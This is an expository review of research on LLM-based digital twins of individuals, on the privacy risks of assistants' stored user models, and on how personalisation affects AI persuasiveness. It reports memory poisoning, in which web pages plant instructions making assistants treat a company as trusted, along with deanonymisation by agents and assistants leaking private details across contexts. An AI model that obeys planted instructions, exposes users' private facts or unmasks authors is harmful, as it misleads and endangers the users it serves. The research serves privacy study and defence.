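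The twins did worse on economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to give a stranger or contribute to a shared pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins built from demographics and 0.29 for those built from interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21, so the twins could have been somewhat more accurate.

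Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### New questions for the same people

Toubia and colleagues used surveys alone, asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. The twins had to predict the participants' answers in well-known experiments on errors of judgement, and whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. The twins scored 71.7% with partial credit, compared with 59.2% for random guesses and 81.7% for the participants when retested. As a share of the retest score, the twins' score was 88%, but random guesses would have scored 72% on the same measure.

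The study didn't compare these twins with simpler ones built from demographics. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Some of the studies used unpublished material that no language model could have seen in training. 1,784 people took part, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered as their twins.

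| Information about the person | Partial-credit accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. Using the full set of answers instead of demographics changed accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation improved to 0.197, which is still weak. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, a twin with this correlation would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

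Peng and colleagues use an example of two people with similar demographics to show how predictions can correlate better with real answers without becoming more accurate. One person rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7, and the other rates it at 4. Twins built from demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins built from fuller data might predict 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each person.

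The language model only partly explains the low correlation, because the 500 answers apparently contained limited information about what people would say in the new studies. The researchers also trained decision trees on the same personal data and on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, and the correlation still stayed below 0.29. The trees needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, so the twins are of some use to a researcher who has no answers yet. Inconsistency in participants' own answers would also have limited the correlation, but the researchers had a retest only for the earlier tasks, so it is unclear how much better a perfect twin could have done.

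### Why the results differ

Detailed information improved accuracy by 12.4 percentage points over demographics in Park and colleagues' study, but by only 0.2 points in the mega-study. This is most likely because the questions in Park's study were more closely related to the information the twins were given. The interviews covered family, work and politics, and so did the survey the twins were tested on. In the mega-study, the twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality scores and logic puzzles.

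German data support this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They randomly set aside 183 questions and used up to 766 others to build the twins. One of their models scored about 0.65 with no personal information, 0.71 with basic demographics and 0.76 with all the information. Correlation across people rose from 0.27 with demographics to 0.50 with all the information, and reached 0.59 in the best setup.

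The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but they gained far more from detailed data than GPT-4.1 did in the mega-study, probably because the hidden questions came from the same survey as that data. Many of the questions were about facts such as housing, income and migration, where one answer often constrains another, and fewer than 4% were about attitudes, values or personality.

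The familiarity of the questions could also matter. The General Social Survey is decades old, and language models have probably seen many of its published results. Knowing the typical answers would help every twin, including those built from demographics, so that knowledge alone can't explain the gain from interviews. But a model may also have learned which answers tend to go together, which would help most when it has many of a person's answers.

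The base model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with a setting that reduces randomness. On Park and colleagues' questions, the small open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% without fine-tuning, against 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference of only 3.8 points. Still, Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the mega-study. The study's data are public, so researchers could test newer models on the same questions.

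The gap between the two projects looks larger than it is because they scored predictions differently. The mega-study gave partial credit, which narrows the range between a guess and a good prediction. Random guesses scored only about 0.19 below the participants' retest score on earlier tasks. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, which gave them a range of about 45 percentage points, from 35% for random guesses to 79.5%.

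The projects also calculated correlation differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in Park and colleagues' 2024 version were calculated across questions within each person. Such a correlation can be high even if the twin uses no information about the individual. If nearly everyone values honesty more than fame, a twin that predicts this for everyone will get part of nearly every person's pattern of answers right.

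In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations both across people and within each person for the same twins. They used the data of Toubia and colleagues with several newer models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations within each person were medium to large. In a separate test on personality, using only the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as using all the available data, which again suggests that relevance matters more than volume.

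Predicting how the same people will answer later is harder. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Dutch panel called LISS in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built twins from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later answers, usually on different topics. On the panel's core questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts and 53.1% when it also had a profile and relevant earlier answers. The best result for any model was 53.6%. Some misses may be due to people changing their minds.

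The twins were much better at reproducing the population's distribution of answers. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, GPT-5.4's distance from the real distribution fell from 0.530 to 0.306. That improvement might help a pollster, but it would hardly help an assistant that has to know what one user thinks.

### How twins distort people

Errors would matter less if they were random, because they would tend to cancel out over many people. But twins err in consistent directions. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated people:

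| Measure | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
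| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Distance towards the most profitable choice in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Simulated twins are more consistent than the real people they model, so their answers overstate how well someone's ideology predicts their other views. Twins also exaggerate the effects of experiments, so a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit too few participants. Giving the twins data from interviews and surveys roughly halved most of these distortions but eliminated none, and it had no effect on the twins' excessive rationality.

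Peng and colleagues group their findings into five distortions, which partly overlap with these eight. The first is insufficient individuation: twins are too much alike. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information and by 0.252 from those of the real people.

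Too little variation isn't always a defect, though. If the correlation between predictions and real answers is $r$, then for the linear predictions with the smallest squared error,

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of predictions}}{\text{standard deviation of real answers}} = r.$$

If predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with people's real answers, the best predictions should vary only half as much as those answers, because staying closer to the average reduces error when the prediction is uncertain. To reproduce the population's full spread, the twins would need extra variation that they can't match to the right people, which would make them less accurate about individuals. Unless its predictions are nearly perfect, the same set of twins can't be ideal both for predicting individuals and for reproducing the population's spread.

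The second distortion is stereotyping. Twins given all 500 of a person's answers differed by only 0.132 from twins given only demographics. This isn't conclusive, because both kinds of twin came from the same model, while people's answers contain inconsistencies that no prediction could match. Park and colleagues found less stereotyping in twins built from interviews and surveys. Those twins agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than they agreed with a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party.

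Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and less concern that online targeting invades privacy than their human counterparts' answers did. A company that used twins to predict whether customers would object to personalised advertising could therefore underestimate the objections. In Toubia and colleagues' study, about 45% of people supported more deportations of people in the country illegally, but only 26% of twins gave that answer. By contrast, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, so partisan bias may depend on the model or the questions.

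Hyper-rationality, another of the five, includes knowing more than real people do. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of twins. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a survey of Europeans over 50. Twins built from demographics made too few mistakes on financial questions and too rarely answered "don't know". Adding about 175 survey answers per person reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

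If twins show human irrationality in a well-known experiment, that is only weak evidence that they behave like people. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment but none in an unpublished one, probably because their training data included the published result.

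Even when twins' average answers are right, the relationships between their answers may differ from those in people. Zhang and Ma tested whether each item in a personality questionnaire reflected its trait equally strongly in people and in twins. They never found this for every item in a questionnaire, so a one-point difference in extraversion between two twins may not mean the same thing as a one-point difference between two people. Jia and colleagues grouped people by similar answers, did the same for twins, and found little agreement between the two sets of groups. A company that used twins to divide its customers into types could therefore end up with types that don't exist among the real customers.

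### Whose twins are less accurate

The remaining distortion in the mega-study is representation bias, in which twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. These traits are more common among the people whose writing and opinions shape language models, which may explain part of the pattern.

Detailed information can narrow such gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the difference between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. The remaining gap may not come from the simulations at all, because the groups' consistency in their own answers, measured by a retest, also differed by 5.2 points. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9, and interviews without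 survey answers widened the gap by race by 1.8 points.

Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or type of household. They didn't compare people by education, income or politics, so this doesn't contradict the mega-study. But they found that twins were much less accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers, and on questions where people disagree. Twins can therefore be equally accurate across demographic groups and still be inaccurate for the unusual members of every group. These people would also gain the most from an assistant that knew them, since generic answers already suit typical users fairly well.

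### From survey answers to decisions

Almost all of these studies test whether a twin can predict a person's survey answers, but what people say they would do can differ from what they do. Park and colleagues came closest to testing real choices with their economic games, where a two-hour interview didn't improve predictions. The games are brief and artificial, so this result doesn't rule out good predictions of everyday behaviour. Park and colleagues suggest that records of past behaviour may work better than interviews for that purpose. For example, a year of restaurant bookings probably predicts the next booking better than a life story does.

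Twins can't yet simply replace people, even in surveys. Wang and colleagues tested whether researchers could survey fewer people by using twins for the rest. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Toubia and colleagues' data and added one on what Americans think their political opponents believe. The twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which people differed from the average. Newer models and more personal data improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed.

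How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. A weak correlation can be profitable for an advertiser who contacts a million people, because small improvements over chance add up. An agent that acts for one person can't rely on averages in this way. If a twin is right 72.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only about 20% of the time. People would repeat all five of their own answers about 32% of the time, so a mismatch isn't always an error. But people are entitled to change their minds, whereas an agent that guesses wrong acts on a choice its user didn't make.

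Twins' errors can also lean in one direction. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. If the twins had decided, at least 41 out of every 100 people would have got the opposite of their choice. Taking the vaccine carries the lower risk of death for anyone likely to catch the flu, so the twins' choice could be defended as good advice, but it misreports what those people wanted. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025 preprint) suggests that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

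Twins may also fail to adjust to events. Zhang and Ma gave them the date and news from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, but this barely improved their predictions of what people said at the time. The models usually recognised the dates and events, so the difficulty was predicting how circumstances would change a particular person's answers.

An agent could avoid some mistakes by asking the user when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Jia and colleagues trained decision trees to forecast whether a twin's answer would match the person's, using the question's topic and format and facts about the respondent. The forecasts were right 70.5% of the time, while the twins matched about 53% of answers. Twins were most likely to match on yes-or-no questions and on stable subjects such as family and religion. Matches were less likely on questions with many possible answers, or about personality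 and leisure, so an agent would need to ask the user about these more often.

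## What can a user model reveal, and to whom?

A user model that predicts a person's choices badly can still contain their diagnosis, their address and the name of their employer. It can expose them in four ways, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others. Take the woman who wanted a table on Friday, whose assistant also knows about her knee injury and her job application:

- The assistant, or anyone else who has her text, can infer things she never disclosed, such as her age or even her name.
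- The assistant can carry a fact from one setting into another, for instance by mentioning her knee in a cover letter.
- Outsiders who deal with the assistant can work out what it knows from what it does.
- Other people can get at the stored records. The company that runs the assistant holds them, a court can order the company to hand them over, and a thief with her password can read them.

### Inferring what a person never disclosed

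Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, made the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary text. *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on transcribed speech, reports that the study's test data came from 520 real Reddit profiles with eight attributes each. The models could infer attributes without having memorised anything about the writers, and anonymising the text did not reliably prevent this. Staab and colleagues also warned that a chatbot could get personal information from its users by asking harmless-looking questions. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) moved from a fixed list of attributes to open-ended profiles of people who post under pseudonyms.

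By November 2026 the best models could often name a writer from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this without giving the models web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the names, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing or from what it knew of their work. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the commenter had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year.

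Someone who has published little is much safer from this method. Fable 5.2 named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but it named the writer of 76% of reviews by those it rated as very familiar. But the safe group may shrink. On 19 Reddit accounts that the model knew only a little, its accuracy rose from 8% to 44% when the researchers let it reason for as long as possible. On public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more, so a snooper could ignore its less confident guesses.

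An agent with web search can identify people the model doesn't already know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost $1 to $4. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the main change is the lower cost. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users, who had never tried to hide, were easier to find than most.

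Redacted conversations with an AI system carry the same risk. Anthropic published its AI interviewer's partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available agents to link six of 24 interviews to particular published works. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 and judged that they had identified nine, although they could not fully verify the matches. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to real people even during tasks that did not call for it. On the sparsest version of a well-known problem, identifying Netflix customers from a few film ratings, the agents found 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

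Guesses about attributes can be much worse than these figures suggest, as Zaman and Garimella found with older users. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study designed to run against stereotype, reports that six frontier models misattributed an author's age and that their confidence was poorly calibrated. A system that is nearly certain, and right, about a prolific writer's name can therefore be just as certain about an unknown writer's age and be wrong.

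### One assistant for health, work and family

Passing on a fact can violate someone's privacy even if the fact is no secret. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that these norms specify the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality.

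Suppose the woman uses one assistant for everything. She has told it about her knee to find a physiotherapist, about the application to improve her letter, and about her brother's divorce to plan a family birthday.

| What the assistant does | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|
| Sends the physiotherapist the history of her injury | Yes, the physiotherapist needs it to treat her |
| Mentions the injury in her application | No, she disclosed it for treatment |
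| Tells her manager that she is away on Thursday for a job interview | No, "away on Thursday" is enough |
| Tells her husband about the interview so that he can collect their daughter | Probably, unless she asked the assistant to keep it private |
| Seats her brother away from his former wife | Yes, if it doesn't tell the other guests why |

The first two rows concern the same fact about the same person and differ only in recipient and purpose, so the assistant could not decide what to do just from a label marking the injury "sensitive". The last row involves a man who may never have used the assistant and has no say in what it remembers about him. Before such assistants existed, her physiotherapist, her manager and her family each knew only part of her life, which did much to keep information from passing between settings. An assistant that knows all of it has to apply each setting's norms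 itself.

Those norms are still unsettled. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users whose judgements depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on the recipient's trustworthiness. The re-identification results suggest that anonymisation deserves less trust.

### How well do assistants keep settings apart?

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each had about 147 remembered details and about 45 tasks, such as writing to a doctor, an employer or a landlord. One of the people, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension. The assistant should mention this when booking his annual physical, but not when writing to his financial adviser.

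The researchers measured completeness, which is the average share of necessary details that the model included. They also measured the violation rate, which is the share of details that the model revealed at least once where it should not have, over all the tasks and five attempts at each.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
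| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation rate of 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing a detail each time, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 5% risk per attempt becomes a 23% risk over five attempts. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one attempt at one task to 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks. Scoring a model on its cumulative risk is harsh, but reasonable for an assistant that someone uses for years, because the user can't take a disclosure back.

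The models usually recognised which area of life a task concerned, but included unnecessary details from within it. When told to protect privacy, they tended to share nearly everything or nearly nothing. GPT-5 labelled what was appropriate to share by playing three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the cases on which all three agreed, so the violations were fairly clear. But GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested, which may have biased the results in its favour.

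These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests that training can improve or worsen the result. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a model with only four billion parameters to respect contextual integrity, and after 48 tasks its violation rate had fallen from about 26% to below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can have the opposite effect. Its example is an assistant that mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

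Even when an assistant is talking only to its user, it can bring up memories where they are irrelevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests for which some of the stored memories were irrelevant. The median model let such a memory distort its answer in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if one of three replies went wrong, so everyday rates should be lower. GPT-5.2 failed in only 4% of cases, but on a separate set of requests it failed to make full use of helpful memories 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates on the two sets were 18% and 2%, so a model can use helpful memories well without always bringing up irrelevant ones.

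### Secrets that no single memory contains

An assistant can also reveal something it never stored as a fact. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, the assistant sees a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each record is harmless alone, but together they show where the user is going, when and why, and the assistant might mention this in something as ordinary as a packing list.

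The researchers invented 288 cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems, with a small open model writing the answers. Although instructed not to volunteer unnecessary private facts, the model stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. When given the full conversations instead of memories, it did so in 22.9% of cases.

The connections between records mattered as much as their contents. In one memory system, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% when the researchers replaced the shared names and identifiers that tied the records to one person but left the service, place and date visible. A filter that checks each memory when the assistant saves it would miss a secret that depends on these connections, because the memory may not yet contain anything sensitive.

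### What an assistant's choices give away

A company can hide the stored profile and still let outsiders learn what is in it. One vegetarian restaurant recommendation is only weak evidence of a stored diet, but Li and colleagues show that someone who deals with a user's agent can combine it with the agent's later choices. If the woman's agent also orders vegetarian catering for an office event, again without anyone mentioning diet, a stored dietary preference becomes a more likely explanation. A freely chosen meat-heavy menu would have counted against that explanation. Neither the recommendation nor the order contains a statement about the woman, so a filter that checks them one at a time is unlikely to flag either.

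Li and colleagues scored how well an outsider could recover the hidden information, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding stored facts and penalises wrong guesses. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, their method scored 0.619. The best of seven earlier methods, most of which try to extract stored text, scored 0.100. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the corresponding scores were 0.500 and 0.180. That test used only 20 facts per service, all about invented users, and the researchers first confirmed that the service had stored each one. It shows that commercial systems can leak this way, but not how often real users' assistants do.

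Defences reduced the leak, but the strongest one also made the agent less useful. Two defences examined each reply before the agent sent it. After 16 further requests, the outsider could still recover about 65% as much with one of them as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the other. A stronger defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the average recovery score to 0.19, compared with 0.32 and 0.44 for the other two. But with this defence the agent scored 0.48 on a benchmark of personalised multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 with the others. No setting of the stronger defence both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as before.

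Some loss of privacy is unavoidable, because choosing a meal the woman can eat also reveals her diet. Under contextual integrity, it's fine for a caterer to learn her diet. It's different if a client notices that her agent always picks venues without stairs and guesses that she has trouble walking.

### Memories that outsiders plant

Outsiders can add to an AI assistant's memory as well as learn from it. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using links and buttons on web pages to slip instructions into people's AI assistants, typically to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their success depended on the assistant and changed as its protections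 improved.

An entry that a web page plants in an assistant's memory can bias recommendations long after the user has forgotten the page. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but users may mistake an entry that praises a supplier for something they once said. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each memory with its origin, which would help if the labels also marked material from web pages.

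### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Separating memories by purpose is the most direct way to apply contextual integrity. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the memories in PersistBench under headings such as health, employment and finance. This reduced leakage between areas by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. The reduction was modest, probably because the model still received every memory. Withholding memories that didn't closely resemble the request reduced leakage to 24%, but the model then failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 71% of cases, up from 23%. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better compromise by having a second language model choose the memories. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

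Anthropic keeps a separate memory for each project, which is a firmer barrier if the user keeps the projects apart. But some facts belong to several areas. A pregnancy, for example, concerns a woman's health, her family and eventually her employer, and Hannoon and colleagues found that memories of this kind could still leak. Separation also doesn't protect the user from the company, a court or a thief, who may be able to reach all the memories.

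Deletion reduces what all of them can find later, if it removes the original chats and files along with the memory. It can't retract what the assistant has already told someone. Deleting old posts also doesn't remove what existing models learned from them in training, so a model could still recognise the writer. Courts can also prevent deletion. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

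Storing the memory on the user's device keeps the full record from the company and from anyone who breaks into its systems or serves it with a court order. But if the language model runs on the company's servers, each request still sends the relevant memories there. Running the model on the device too avoids this, but may mean using a weaker model. In *CIMemories*, the small Mistral-7B had a violation rate of 56.9%, more than twice GPT-5's, although the result in *It Takes Two* suggests that special training could make up much of the difference. Other people still see a local assistant's messages and choices, and a thief can take the device.

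Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing only what a task requires. If done too bluntly, it removes information the assistant needs. When Yang and colleagues masked personal details in one system's memories, disclosure of the combined secrets fell from 13.9% to zero, but the share of tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 20.2% to 5.2%. Having a second model remove unnecessary details from the finished answer instead eliminated nearly all disclosure without reducing the overall completion rate. However, that model had been told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

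Data minimisation also leaves clues to a person's identity in the data that is kept. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the author of 10.4% of the rewritten comments, compared with 16.8% of the originals.

For the Friday dinner, the agent only needs to ask the restaurant for a table for four and some vegetarian dishes. The restaurant will gather that someone in the party doesn't eat meat, which it has to know. It won't learn who that is, or that one of the guests has a bad knee and is looking for a new job.

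## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

The restaurant has no use for the diner's knee injury or her job search, but these details might be useful to someone who wants to influence her. A clinic could use a user model in three ways. It could tailor the message by writing her an advertisement about getting back to running. It could choose whom to address by sending a standard advertisement only to people with bad knees. It could also adapt during a conversation by having a chatbot change its argument according to her replies. An experiment on one of these uses provides little evidence about the others.

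Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. The numbers show how far each message would move each group on a 100-point scale:

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about jobs | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Message about health care | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

If the campaign sends everyone the jobs message, it moves people by 8 points on average. If it tailors by sending each group the message that works better for that group, the average rises to 8.5. If it can afford to reach only half the voters, sending the jobs message to younger voters alone moves each recipient by 10 points on average, compared with 8 for recipients picked at random. In this example, choosing whom to address gains four times as much as tailoring. A campaign that didn't know anyone's age could still reach 8.5 by first asking each person a question and adapting to the answer.

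More generally, let $\tau_i(m)$ be the effect of message $m$ on person $i$. The most that tailoring can add is

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\left[\max_m \tau_i(m)\right] - \max_m\left[\operatorname{mean}_i \tau_i(m)\right],$$

which is the average effect when everyone gets their own best message, minus the average effect of the best single message. If one message works best for everyone, this is zero, however much the campaign knows. Choosing whom to address could still pay in that case, because some people would move further than others. The formula also assumes that the campaign never picks the wrong message. With a faulty user model, tailoring can do worse than sending everyone the same thing.

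Most experiments with language models have tested tailoring, sometimes within a conversation. None of those described below tested choosing whom to address.

### Debates against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides much-cited evidence that tailoring makes an AI more persuasive. The researchers had 900 Americans debate propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

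When GPT-4 had personal details about participants, they had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than when they debated a human without those details (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When the two opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. Human debaters didn't benefit from the same details, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

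This comparison changes both the debater and the information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that this was a calculation error. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with personal information having no benefit or a very large one.

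It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal details. Its writing style was about the same with and without them, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues instead. The format was also unusual because participants began by defending an assigned position, which people who ask an assistant for advice don't normally do. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had been arguing and away from their opponent's.

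### Messages matched to personality

Other evidence that personalisation helps comes from messages based on psychological profiles instead of demographics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to match recipients' psychological traits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these messages outperformed non-personalised ones across four studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adds that the matched advertisements sometimes raised the price people were willing to pay. Telling recipients that an AI had written the messages made little difference.

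The survey also describes an experiment by Simchon and colleagues in which people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. Such judgements are weaker evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion or a purchase, because people can admire an argument without accepting it.

### Small gains in the largest experiments

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages written by GPT-4 were no more persuasive when tailored to the recipient's demographic attributes. Using more attributes, or different ones, didn't change this result. Both tailored and untailored messages changed people's opinions.

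Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into this result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they thought later experiments might find an advantage.

A much larger experiment did find that personalization made AI more persuasive, but only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between people whose model tried to persuade them and a control group that had no such conversation.

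They tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained the model on earlier persuasive conversations together with information about the people in them. This included their ratings and explanations, and nine demographic and political facts such as age and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same kinds of information how persuasive a reply would be. It then picked the most promising of several candidate replies at each turn.

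Without personalisation, the models moved people by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%. No single method added more than one point in any of the studies.

Other changes to the system mattered more. When the instructions said only to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.34 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. The table compares the gains, which come from direct statistical comparisons and so may differ slightly from the result of subtracting averages:

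| Change | Effect before the change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, all three methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
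| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

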